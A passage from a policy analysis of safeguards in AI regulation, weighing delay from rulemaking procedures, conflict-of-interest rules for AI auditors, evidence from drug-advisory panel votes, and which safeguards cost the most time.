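Some safeguards would make regulation much slower. The GAO found in 2012 that the federal workplace safety agency had taken more than seven years, on average, to issue a standard, partly because of the consultation and analysis required. If an AI standard took seven years and came out today, work on it would have begun before GPT-3 was released. Companies that dislike a rule benefit from delay, so a procedure meant to limit their influence can help them instead.

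Strict rules on conflicts of interest could also exclude the people who know most. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs expertise to match every role in the development team. Many people with that expertise have worked for a frontier developer or have friends at one. Banning all of them might leave independent evaluators whom developers could easily mislead.

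A 2006 study by Peter Lurie and colleagues suggests that bans on financial conflicts may gain little in some cases. They examined votes by the US drug regulator's outside advisers and found that excluding those with financial conflicts would have made the votes somewhat less favourable to the drugs, but wouldn't have changed the majority at any meeting studied. However, those panels had many members, so one biased adviser could do limited damage. Bias matters more when a developer has a single evaluator, because there are no other members to outvote them.

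Some of these safeguards would cause much more delay than others. Assigning an evaluator from an approved list needn't take longer than letting the company pick one, and publishing a lobbyist's proposed wording takes a legislator's office a few minutes. Giving outside groups a right to negotiate and sue could add years of disputes, so it needs stronger evidence that regulators would otherwise fail to enforce the law.
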